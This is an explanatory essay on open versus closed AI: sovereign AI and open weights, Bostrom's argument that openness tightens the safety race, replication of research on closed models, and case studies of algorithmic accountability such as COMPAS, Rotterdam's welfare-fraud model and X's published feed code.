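Governments, like companies, worry about dependence, and more of them now want AI sovereignty, meaning control over how AI is built and run within their borders. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. In Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, one of the index's compilers reports that it lists 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, and that 50 of the projects are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their model, 17 start from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and 4 do both. More than half therefore rely at least partly on weights that somebody else chose to publish.

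CNAS (2026) found that most of those weights are foreign, and that three-fifths of the foreign models are American. Llama was still the most common base in mid-2026, although Meta was by then calling its newest models Muse. So published weights can stay useful after their developer has moved to newer models, but a ministry that builds on them has no say in whether anyone improves them.

Events in 2026 gave governments reason to want models they can host. The American ban that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline lasted only weeks, but the lost trust will be hard to win back, according to an essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, speaking at a CNAS discussion, expected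 much of the world to lean at least slightly towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

Hosting a model locally also deals with one objection to Chinese AI. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully sent users' data to China. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, points out that a copy of the model on a German server would not send data to China.

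Openness does not remove dependence altogether. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically swaps one dependency for another. Another essay in Lawfare compares these models to the Chinese telephone equipment that Ethiopia bought some twenty years ago, largely on credit and without competitive bidding. Ethiopia regained some bargaining power only by splitting a later contract between two Chinese suppliers. The comparison fits the cloud services and chips that a supplier sells alongside a model better than it fits the weights, which the buyer can keep running even after falling out with the seller. Chips are a harder problem, because no country controls everything it needs to make them. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that for most countries sovereignty means choosing which dependencies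 to accept.

The suppliers may also stop publishing their models. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and APIs, or anything already public, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the best models as a main target. In July, officials had discussed curbs with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, including a possible ban on the public release of the most advanced models. CNAS (2026), introducing its October analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, wrote that the draft "signaled a potential shift" in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

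If China adopts the draft as it stands, a foreign government could still buy access to the best Chinese models as a service, but might not get the weights to run in its own data centre. Sovereignty projects are meant to avoid relying on that kind of access. The models the government had already downloaded would slowly fall behind. For newer ones, it could turn to American developers, France's Mistral or publicly funded projects like Apertus. These alternatives would prevent a sudden cut-off, but might not keep it close to the frontier.

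### Charges of self-interest

Supporters and opponents of open AI accuse each other of presenting business interests as principles. Widder, Whittaker and West argue that powerful companies are trying to shape policy both with claims that openness serves democracy and with claims that it threatens safety.

Closed developers stand to gain from fear of open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones, whatever the motives of the people who asked for the rules. One of Anthropic's main fears, in its published position on open-weight models, is that authoritarian states will use powerful AI for military superiority and repression. This fear doesn't depend on whether models are open, and Anthropic writes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the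 Chinese army. Although the fear is not an argument for banning open models, any policy that slows Chinese developers also slows some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Open developers have their own interests. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, praises open models as a protection against lock-in, but Nvidia also sells the processors that most of them run on. Meta and Alibaba championed openness and then closed their flagship models for a time. Moonshot has been more candid. It calls Kimi K3 "open weight" and never "open source", and Willison gives it credit for that.

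When someone profits from a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it, though the claim may still be true. How a company acts when principle and profit conflict is more informative. Meta's and Alibaba's retreats from openness suggest that it depended on business conditions. A closed developer's refusal to publish weights is very weak evidence of principle, because keeping them private is both cautious and profitable. Holding back a model that it could have sold as a service would be more convincing. For facts about risk, it makes sense to rely on sources with no model to sell, such as the UK institute that measured the gap in cyber capabilities.

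### Spreading power and tightening the race

Both camps mostly assume that dispersing control over AI through openness would be good. Bostrom questioned this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to mean publishing code and scientific ideas promptly, and he was mainly concerned with the period just before someone builds AI far more capable than people.

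Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of such AI for itself. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them are close to the leader. But a leader with close rivals can't delay as long for safety work without being overtaken. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a year's lead can stop to build it and still be ahead, while one with a month's lead would fall behind. A narrow lead also makes it harder to adopt safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

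More competitors also means a greater chance that at least one is reckless. If each developer independently had a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is about 27 per cent with three developers (1 − 0.9³) and about 88 per cent with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Bostrom was less sure who would gain power. If computing is the bottleneck, openness favours those who can already afford it. He thought this might spread influence fairly widely, since many governments and companies can buy computers, whereas Widder, Whittaker and West see computing as the main source of concentration. If ideas are the bottleneck, openness helps small groups, because one final insight added to shared knowledge could be enough to win.

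The argument has some force for current models. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which would leave a leader too little time for Bostrom's six-month pause. But the leading American companies would be racing each other even if nobody published any weights, so openness accounts for only part of the pressure. Releasing weights months after a model's launch also helps rivals less than immediately publishing code and ideas, which is what Bostrom had in mind.

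He thought it desirable for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, so that outsiders could contribute to safety work and monitor developers' plans.

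## Can AI research be replicated when models are closed?

Outsiders can monitor a developer's safety work, or any other research that uses AI, only if they can check the reported results. This usually means trying to get the same results again. Researchers do this in three ways, which require access to different parts of a system.

Rerunning a study means using its original code and data to see whether they produce the same numbers. Replicating it means repeating it independently, with new code or data, to see whether the conclusion holds. Retraining means building the model again, either to confirm the developer's account or to change one thing and measure the effect. Researchers don't agree on what to call these. Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, notes that the definition of "reproducibility" is contested and that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society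 for computer scientists, has changed its own.

| | Parts needed | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a study | The study's code and data, and the same version of the model | Only while the developer offers that version | Yes | Yes |
| Replicate a study | A detailed description of the method, and a suitable model | Often, through the developer's service | Yes | Yes |
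| Retrain the model | Training data, training code, settings and computing power | No | No | Yes, for those who can afford it |

Researchers can study what a model does from its weights alone. But Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position* that people who have only the weights can hardly tell what data or training method produced them. If a developer reports that adding mathematics textbooks to the training data made its model better at legal questions, anyone with the weights can confirm the legal score. But testing the explanation requires training one model with the textbooks and another without them, which only a fully open release allows.

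### The breast-screening dispute

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google Health described in *Nature* an AI system that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. They reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations other than the ones it had learned from. They did not release the code, because it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, but they wrote that their description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

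In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains and colleagues (2020) found that the published description of one AI system was not detailed enough to replicate it. The system combined three neural networks. For two of them, the description omitted the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the length of training. It also omitted the settings for the random alterations made to the training images, which can change a model's performance considerably.

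The critics accepted that Google could not post patients' scans online, but they did not think privacy excused withholding the code. They said Google could have published the code, even if nobody else could run it, along with a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. It could also have released the system's predictions next to the correct answers, so that others could redo the statistics, or let a few independent investigators see the data. Without such material, they wrote, the paper became "a promotion of a closed technology".

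McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. Any researcher could already apply to use the larger of their two datasets, and another group had published results from it. The other dataset belonged to an American hospital system, so they had no right to share it. They still declined to publish the remaining code, which they said had "scant scientific value". They also kept the trained model private, for several reasons. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people might use it on patients without approval. Its weights might reveal information about the patients whose data it was trained on. Companies also need to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it.

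The point about the American data is hard to answer, but it doesn't apply to the code. The medical-device argument is a good reason not to give the model to clinics, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a few approved researchers. The protest got the missing settings published, so other teams could at least try to rebuild the method, but they still couldn't verify the published scores of Google's own model.

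As a compromise, some developers of mammography classifiers contribute their models to a shared repository. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes software that sets up each contributed model, runs it on a dataset the user chooses and calculates its accuracy, so a hospital can compare models on its own scans.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two of its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind had published the code of AlphaFold 2, but when it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it released neither the code nor the weights. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules. This could help with drug discovery, according to Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that uses the model for that purpose.

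Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. IndiaAI, an Indian government site, reported that the website restricted the number and types of predictions they could make. Most importantly, they could not use it to predict how a protein would behave with a potential drug. DeepMind said this balanced research access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting the restrictions, and DeepMind quickly promised to release the code within six months.

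DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November 2024, with conditions. Anyone may download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics can request the weights. DeepMind decides whether to approve each request, according to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*. The terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* restrict both the weights and the model's predictions to non-commercial organisations. The release does not include training code, so academics can rerun DeepMind's tests but can't retrain AlphaFold 3.

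By then other teams were rebuilding it from the published description. CBIRT, a bioinformatics news site, lists versions by the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance, Chai-1 by the start-up Chai Discovery, and a less capable but unrestricted version by Ligo Biosciences. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 that November with its training code, under a licence that allows commercial use. The OpenFold consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, also on permissive terms.

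These rebuilds support DeepMind's side of the argument to some extent. If several teams can follow a paper and arrive at similar models, that is stronger evidence that the method works than a rerun of DeepMind's own code would have been. But each team had to pay for the training again, which a small university laboratory could not have done. The approach also depends on the developer publishing its method. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported results from a more accurate system for drug design but withheld the code, the weights and most details of how it works.

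### Studies that rely on a closed service

Many researchers send prompts to a company's service and study the answers or use them as data, without ever training a model. More than half of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family used a closed one, which its owner could change or withdraw.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known demonstration of the problem. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

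Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explained why the results didn't show that the model had become less capable. The test of prime numbers included only primes. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither seems to have been working out the answer. If the test had used only non-prime numbers, the June version would have looked better. In the coding test, the June version's programs failed largely because it put formatting marks around the code, which the test did not remove. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to their test and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84 per cent for the March version to 51 per cent for the June version.

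The paper measured a change in behaviour, which many people mistook for a loss of ability. But a change in behaviour can still prevent replication. A psychologist who used GPT-4 to sort survey answers in March might have got different categories in June, even if the model was just as able.

Developers now often let researchers specify a dated version of a model. This prevents silent replacement until the developer retires that version, but it doesn't guarantee identical behaviour in the meantime. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three bugs in the system serving its Claude models had lowered the quality of answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The model's name stayed the same, so a researcher collecting data at the time would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

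Even on a service that works properly, the same prompt can produce different answers. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and switching this randomness off does not remove all the variation. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model with the randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. They differed because the server processed requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changed the rounding in the calculations. After the company rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can make the same fix, but users of a closed service have to rely on its owner to make it.

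Researchers make replication harder when they keep poor records. Research Information's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce* lists an unstated model version among its warning signs. Researchers who noted the version can add it later, but that won't help anyone rerun the study if the developer has retired that version. A model can also become unavailable during an experiment, as Claude Fable 5 temporarily did in 2026, forcing researchers to wait or start again with another model.

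Researchers avoid most of these problems if they run their own copy of an open-weight model, but not if they use a host that changes its software or compresses the weights.

How much a closed model hinders replication depends on what the researchers claim. If they claim that language models in general tend to flatter their users, others can test that on different models, and the finding is more convincing if it holds for all of them. If they claim that one particular model diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, nobody can check it once that model is no longer available.

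### Errors that open code exposes

Even completely open research can be wrong. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) examines data leakage, an error in which a model scores well because of a false connection between its inputs and the right answers. A common cause is failing to separate the training data from the test data. For example, researchers may fill gaps in a dataset with estimates based on all of it before setting part of it aside for testing, which leaves traces of the training data in the test data. In other cases, the inputs reveal the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

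Their survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. The published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), lowered the count to 294. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts are probably too low, because most of the reviews behind them examined only the papers' text and not the code.

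Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars to find out what the code would reveal. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that made such predictions, evaluated them on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 papers contained leakage. Those were also the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

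Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, all of which had appeared in leading political science journals. Kapoor and Narayanan found them after publication, and only because the authors had shared everything and the two went looking. Errors can't be found this way when authors share nothing, so a field that starts sharing its code may seem to become less reliable even though its errors are becoming easier to correct.

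### What rules on sharing have achieved

NeurIPS was the first leading AI conference to introduce a reproducibility checklist, in 2019. Authors state whether they provide things like code, data and hardware details. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), organisers reject any paper without the checklist, but answering "No" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. Authors may therefore withhold their code if they disclose that they are doing so. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that more than 75 per cent of submissions to the NeurIPS programme included reproducibility materials when the checklist asked for them.

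Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024.

The checklists seem to be only partly responsible for the improvement. Code sharing was already rising by about 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019, and afterwards it rose by about 5.8 points a year. At NeurIPS, the rate of increase hardly changed. Checklists apparently work best where authors can comply by adding a sentence, such as one reporting the hardware they used. Those reports went from rising by 0.8 points a year at NeurIPS to rising by 11.7.

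Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64 per cent of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28 per cent in 2014. They did not rerun the papers. They took success rates from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, who tried to replicate 30 highly cited studies and had to drop eight because the data or hardware were out of reach. Of the remaining 22, they succeeded with six of the seven that shared code and data (86 per cent) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33 per cent). In 2024, 64 per cent of papers had both and another 27 per cent had only open data:

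0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The remaining 9 per cent used private data and add nothing to the total. The estimate equals the share of papers with code and data only by coincidence. It is very uncertain, because six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 97 per cent. It also assumes that the success rate from a few well-known studies applies to every paper over eleven years. The rise in sharing is much better established than the rise in reproducibility.

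More surprisingly, Gundersen and colleagues found that poorly documented or incomplete code did not make replication less likely to succeed, as long as the authors shared it, but poorly documented data did. That is encouraging, since research code is often untidy. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that 80 per cent of authors who publish code do not package it for others to install. Replication is possible without shared code, though harder. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an attempt to rebuild the methods of 255 papers from their text alone, which succeeded for 63.5 per cent. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85 per cent.

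More recently, code sharing has declined. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, three of which are also in Coakley and colleagues' sample. At two of the conferences, the decline had started in 2023. They can't say why, but one reason they have encountered for withholding code is that companies want to slow down competitors. Withholding code may also reduce a paper's citations. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, although better papers may simply be more likely to come with code.

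Medical researchers share less, and they share little beyond what journals require. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that one leading journal, *Radiology*, required authors to disclose their code. Of the journal's 21 studies using deep learning (the training of large neural networks), 14 shared the code, but only two shared the trained model, which the journal did not require. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 371 studies and found that only 17.5 per cent shared any code.

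*Science in the Age of AI* (2024), a report by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, found that black-box and often proprietary AI tools, poor documentation, and unequal access to code, data and computing power were limiting the reproducibility of research. In the Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), Alison Noble, who chaired the report's working group, compared AI systems to a scientific colleague who can offer useful ideas, but said "you would expect to be able to verify them yourself".

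The Royal Society points to UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science for guidance on rigour. The Society wants funders to ask for reproducibility checklists and pay for shared computing. It also suggests that governments consider requiring companies to release the training data, benchmarks and methods behind their research. Judging by the radiology figures, such a rule would probably have to list each item companies must release, including the weights.

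Some researchers will still be unable to release their models, for legal or commercial reasons. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that these researchers instead give reviewers the automatic logs of their experiments, and the model's outputs with the code that scores them. Reviewers could then recalculate the published results without seeing the model. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short scoring program and up to an hour for a longer one. This check would catch copying mistakes and scores that could not have come from those outputs. A dishonest author could still forge the outputs, and errors like those in the civil-war papers would probably get through.

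## Does publishing an algorithm make its decisions accountable?

Shared code helps researchers find each other's mistakes. People scored by a court or welfare office also need an explanation of their score and a correction if it is wrong. An algorithm's decisions are accountable if the organisation using it has to provide both. Two investigations by journalists give an idea of how much publication would help, because one team had the outcomes but not the code, while the other had the code but no outcomes.

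### COMPAS: outcomes without code

American courts use COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The program calculates its scores from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or officials take from records. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Northpointe had shared the basics of the formula with its reporters but withheld the exact calculations as proprietary.

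ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters tested the algorithm's risk scores without access to the calculations behind them. They used Florida's open-records law to get two years of scores from Broward County, matched these with public criminal records, and checked who had reoffended within two years. They had enough follow-up data to do this for 7,214 defendants.

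| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but COMPAS had rated them medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but COMPAS had rated them low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the second row because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be scored as higher risk. Northpointe disputed this, citing figures like those in the last row, where black and white defendants scored as higher risk reoffended at about the same rate.

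The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a score generally can't satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of people rated risky who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of harmless people rated risky is then:

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

Across all defendants, 61 per cent of those COMPAS rated risky reoffended, and 37 per cent of those who reoffended had not been rated risky. If these rates had been the same for black and white defendants, and the groups had differed only in how often they reoffended, COMPAS would still have rated as risky about 42 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 per cent of the white defendants who did not. Publishing Northpointe's code could not have settled the argument, because it is about which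 kind of fairness matters more.

The code would, however, have helped show what drives the scores. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to infer parts of the formula from public data. It concludes, contrary to ProPublica, that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race once the analysis accounts for the uneven way scores change with age. It also finds that courts may often be using miscalculated scores. Defendants who can't see the calculation have little chance of noticing such an error.

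ProPublica published its own data, so others could check its work too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This inflated the figures in the first and last rows of the table, but not the error rates in between.

### Rotterdam: code without outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model scored each person from 0 to 1 using 315 facts, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 each year.

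Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to obtain a system like this. Only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the file containing the charts turned out to include the real records, without names.

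The reporters could now experiment on the model. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be placed there as people with good Dutch. The training data also contained a likely source of error. Age was the most important input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

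The city did not release the labels showing who had committed fraud, so Braun and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. ProPublica could calculate this kind of error rate for COMPAS.

Rotterdam had stopped using the model before any of this came out. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it did so in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city already had code for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often but had never run it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The auditors got the model switched off, and the reporters later gave the public a much better explanation of what had gone wrong.

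### X's recommendation code

Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that outsiders would be able to predict "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would show people. Fortune (2023) reported that he also presented the release as a way to expose any "shadow banning", the practice of quietly hiding someone's posts.

The code Twitter published showed that it multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. But the code came without the trained models or the user data behind them, so nobody could use it to find out why a particular post had reached a particular person, as Arvind Narayanan pointed out in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter also kept the formula for weighing likes against replies out of the code because it changed often, and published it separately.

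Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of the feed code that X published in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each step back to what it depends on, and at 13 points they reached something X had not released. For example, all 30 weights for combining the predicted reactions to a post were set to zero in the published code, and X kept the real values elsewhere. X's language model Grok could label posts as spam or low quality, but the code did not define these terms. Bekavac and Mayer could see that the ranking model took an author's paid verification into account, but not whether this helped the author. They also found leftover 2023 code that no longer ran, which a less careful auditor could have mistaken for current policy.

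In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in which a Grok-like model predicts how each user will react to each post. X left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added a small demonstration model in May, according to its release notes (2026).

On 13 August it finally released the working weights, along with its filtering rules and the code for training the full model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release, lists the main values. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. The system multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that the viewer will take that action. Suppose it predicts a 10 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a reply, 0.1 per cent of a copied link and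 0.005 per cent of a report:

0.5 × 10% + 5 × 1% + 20 × 0.1% − 234 × 0.005% ≈ 0.108

If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.05 per cent, the score falls to 0.003 and the post practically disappears from that person's feed. Anyone can now calculate the score, but the predictions come from a model that X trained on its users' behaviour. Outsiders who train their own model on the synthetic data in the release will get different predictions.

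They also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July that independent auditors would check this, but X had not yet named any or explained how they would do it, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026).

A much simpler disclosure may be more useful for addressing the original worry about shadow banning. The August update let users check their own posts for restrictions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*), and X extended this tool in September (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

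### The limits of transparency

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, anticipated many of these problems in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They list ten limitations of transparency. For example, people who can see inside a system may not understand it, and even if they do, they may not have the power to change it. Organisations can also hide what matters among large amounts of irrelevant material, and a snapshot of a changing system goes out of date. In 2023 Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied had received only two substantial updates since its first release.

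Ananny and Crawford recommend examining people, rules and machines together. That makes sense for Rotterdam, where people decided to record comments on claimants' appearance, investigate the top 1,000, and send inspectors to their homes. Disclosure still matters, because the reporters needed the code and the model to show what the machine contributed.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

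Some rules stop working once everyone knows them. If a tax office announces which returns it will audit, people who cheat will change their returns to avoid an audit. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose a way to hold such an office to its rule without publishing it. The office first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule but prevents the office from changing it later. After each decision, the office supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that it applied the committed rule without revealing the rule.

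A simplified example shows how a commitment can hold an office to its rule. Suppose a welfare office gives claimants 3 points for each late report and 1 point for each unexplained deposit, and wants to keep these weights secret. It picks a random number for each weight, here 4 and 2. It then does the following sums, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

- **Late reports:** 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, remainder 4
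- **Deposits:** 2¹ × 3² = 18, remainder 18

The office publishes 4 and 18 before it scores anyone. Later it tells a claimant with two late reports and one deposit that her score is 7 (2 × 3 + 1 × 1). It also gives her the matching sum of the random numbers, 10 (2 × 4 + 1 × 2).

She can check this without knowing the weights. Using the published numbers and her own record, she works out 4² × 18¹ = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12. She then works out 2⁷ × 3¹⁰ from the two numbers the office gave her, and again gets a remainder of 12. Different remainders would have shown that the office had not used the weights it committed to.

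Numbers this small are easy to fake, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Two claimants who compared their scores could also work out the weights. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing only that a score is above or below the threshold for an investigation.

The method guarantees that the office applies the same rule to everyone, but not that the rule is fair or that the facts in the claimant's file are true. It wouldn't catch a COMPAS score based on a clerk's typing error, for example. A court would still need the power to order the office to disclose what it had sealed. In principle, X could use such proofs to show that it runs the code it publishes, but proving each step of a large neural network's computation takes far more computing power than running the network.

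### Sending the code to the data

The OPAL project, whose founders include the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London and the phone company Orange, uses "open algorithms" in another sense. A government can learn from phone records where people live and travel, but the records are too sensitive to share. OPAL therefore sends the code to the data. Experts vet an algorithm and publish it, and the phone company runs it on its own servers and releases only aggregate answers. A statistics office that asks how many people spend the night in each district gets a total for each district without seeing anyone's movements.

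OPAL ran pilots in Senegal with Sonatel, part of Orange, and in Colombia with Telefónica, working with the national statistics offices. The pilots produced a working platform, algorithms for statistics such as population density, and local committees to judge whether proposed uses were ethical. There is much less evidence that the results changed any government policy.

OPAL was meant for statistics, but the same arrangement could have supplied the error rates missing from the Rotterdam investigation. The city could have run the reporters' code on its own fraud labels and returned only the rates for men and women. It would have had to limit how many questions they could ask and how detailed those were, because someone who asks enough narrow questions can work out facts about individuals.

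### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations often object that people will exploit any rule they publish, and people do try. Two weeks after X's August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians on how native video, reply loops and link penalties affected their reach. But X users had also shared supposed tricks in January, when the weights were still secret. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that users couldn't possibly draw such conclusions from the January release.

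The damage depends on what people have to do to get a better score. If welfare claimants start reporting changes on time because late reports count against them, the office gets what it wanted. But if spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, publication has defeated the filter. People also can't change many of the inputs that mattered in Rotterdam, such as age.

Narayanan replies that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. X's defence against organised complaints is an example. According to Antipov, a report affects ranking only if the person reporting the post came across it in their home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should achieve little. Publishing that rule doesn't help the group much. For spam filters and fraud checks, though, it seems better to keep some details secret and verify the systems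 through inspections or cryptographic proofs.

Northpointe withheld its calculations as trade secrets, and a company that has spent years on a formula has a fair claim to keep competitors from copying it. But the COMPAS formula may not have been worth much to competitors. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a model using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. For social media feeds, Narayanan thinks the data matter much more than the code, and a company can publish its ranking rules while keeping its data private.

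Courts have disagreed about how far trade secrets should shield algorithms from disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS risk scores at sentencing without seeing the formula, as long as they were warned of the scores' limitations. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about automated credit scoring that people are entitled to an explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

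### Registers and disclosure duties

Public registers require less disclosure than publishing code does. An entry typically lists a system's purpose, who runs it, what data it uses and how people are involved in its decisions. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in 2020, and the Netherlands launched a national one in 2022. Rotterdam's claimants could have learned from such an entry that the fraud model existed, but not whether it had flagged them. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) found that most municipalities were less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

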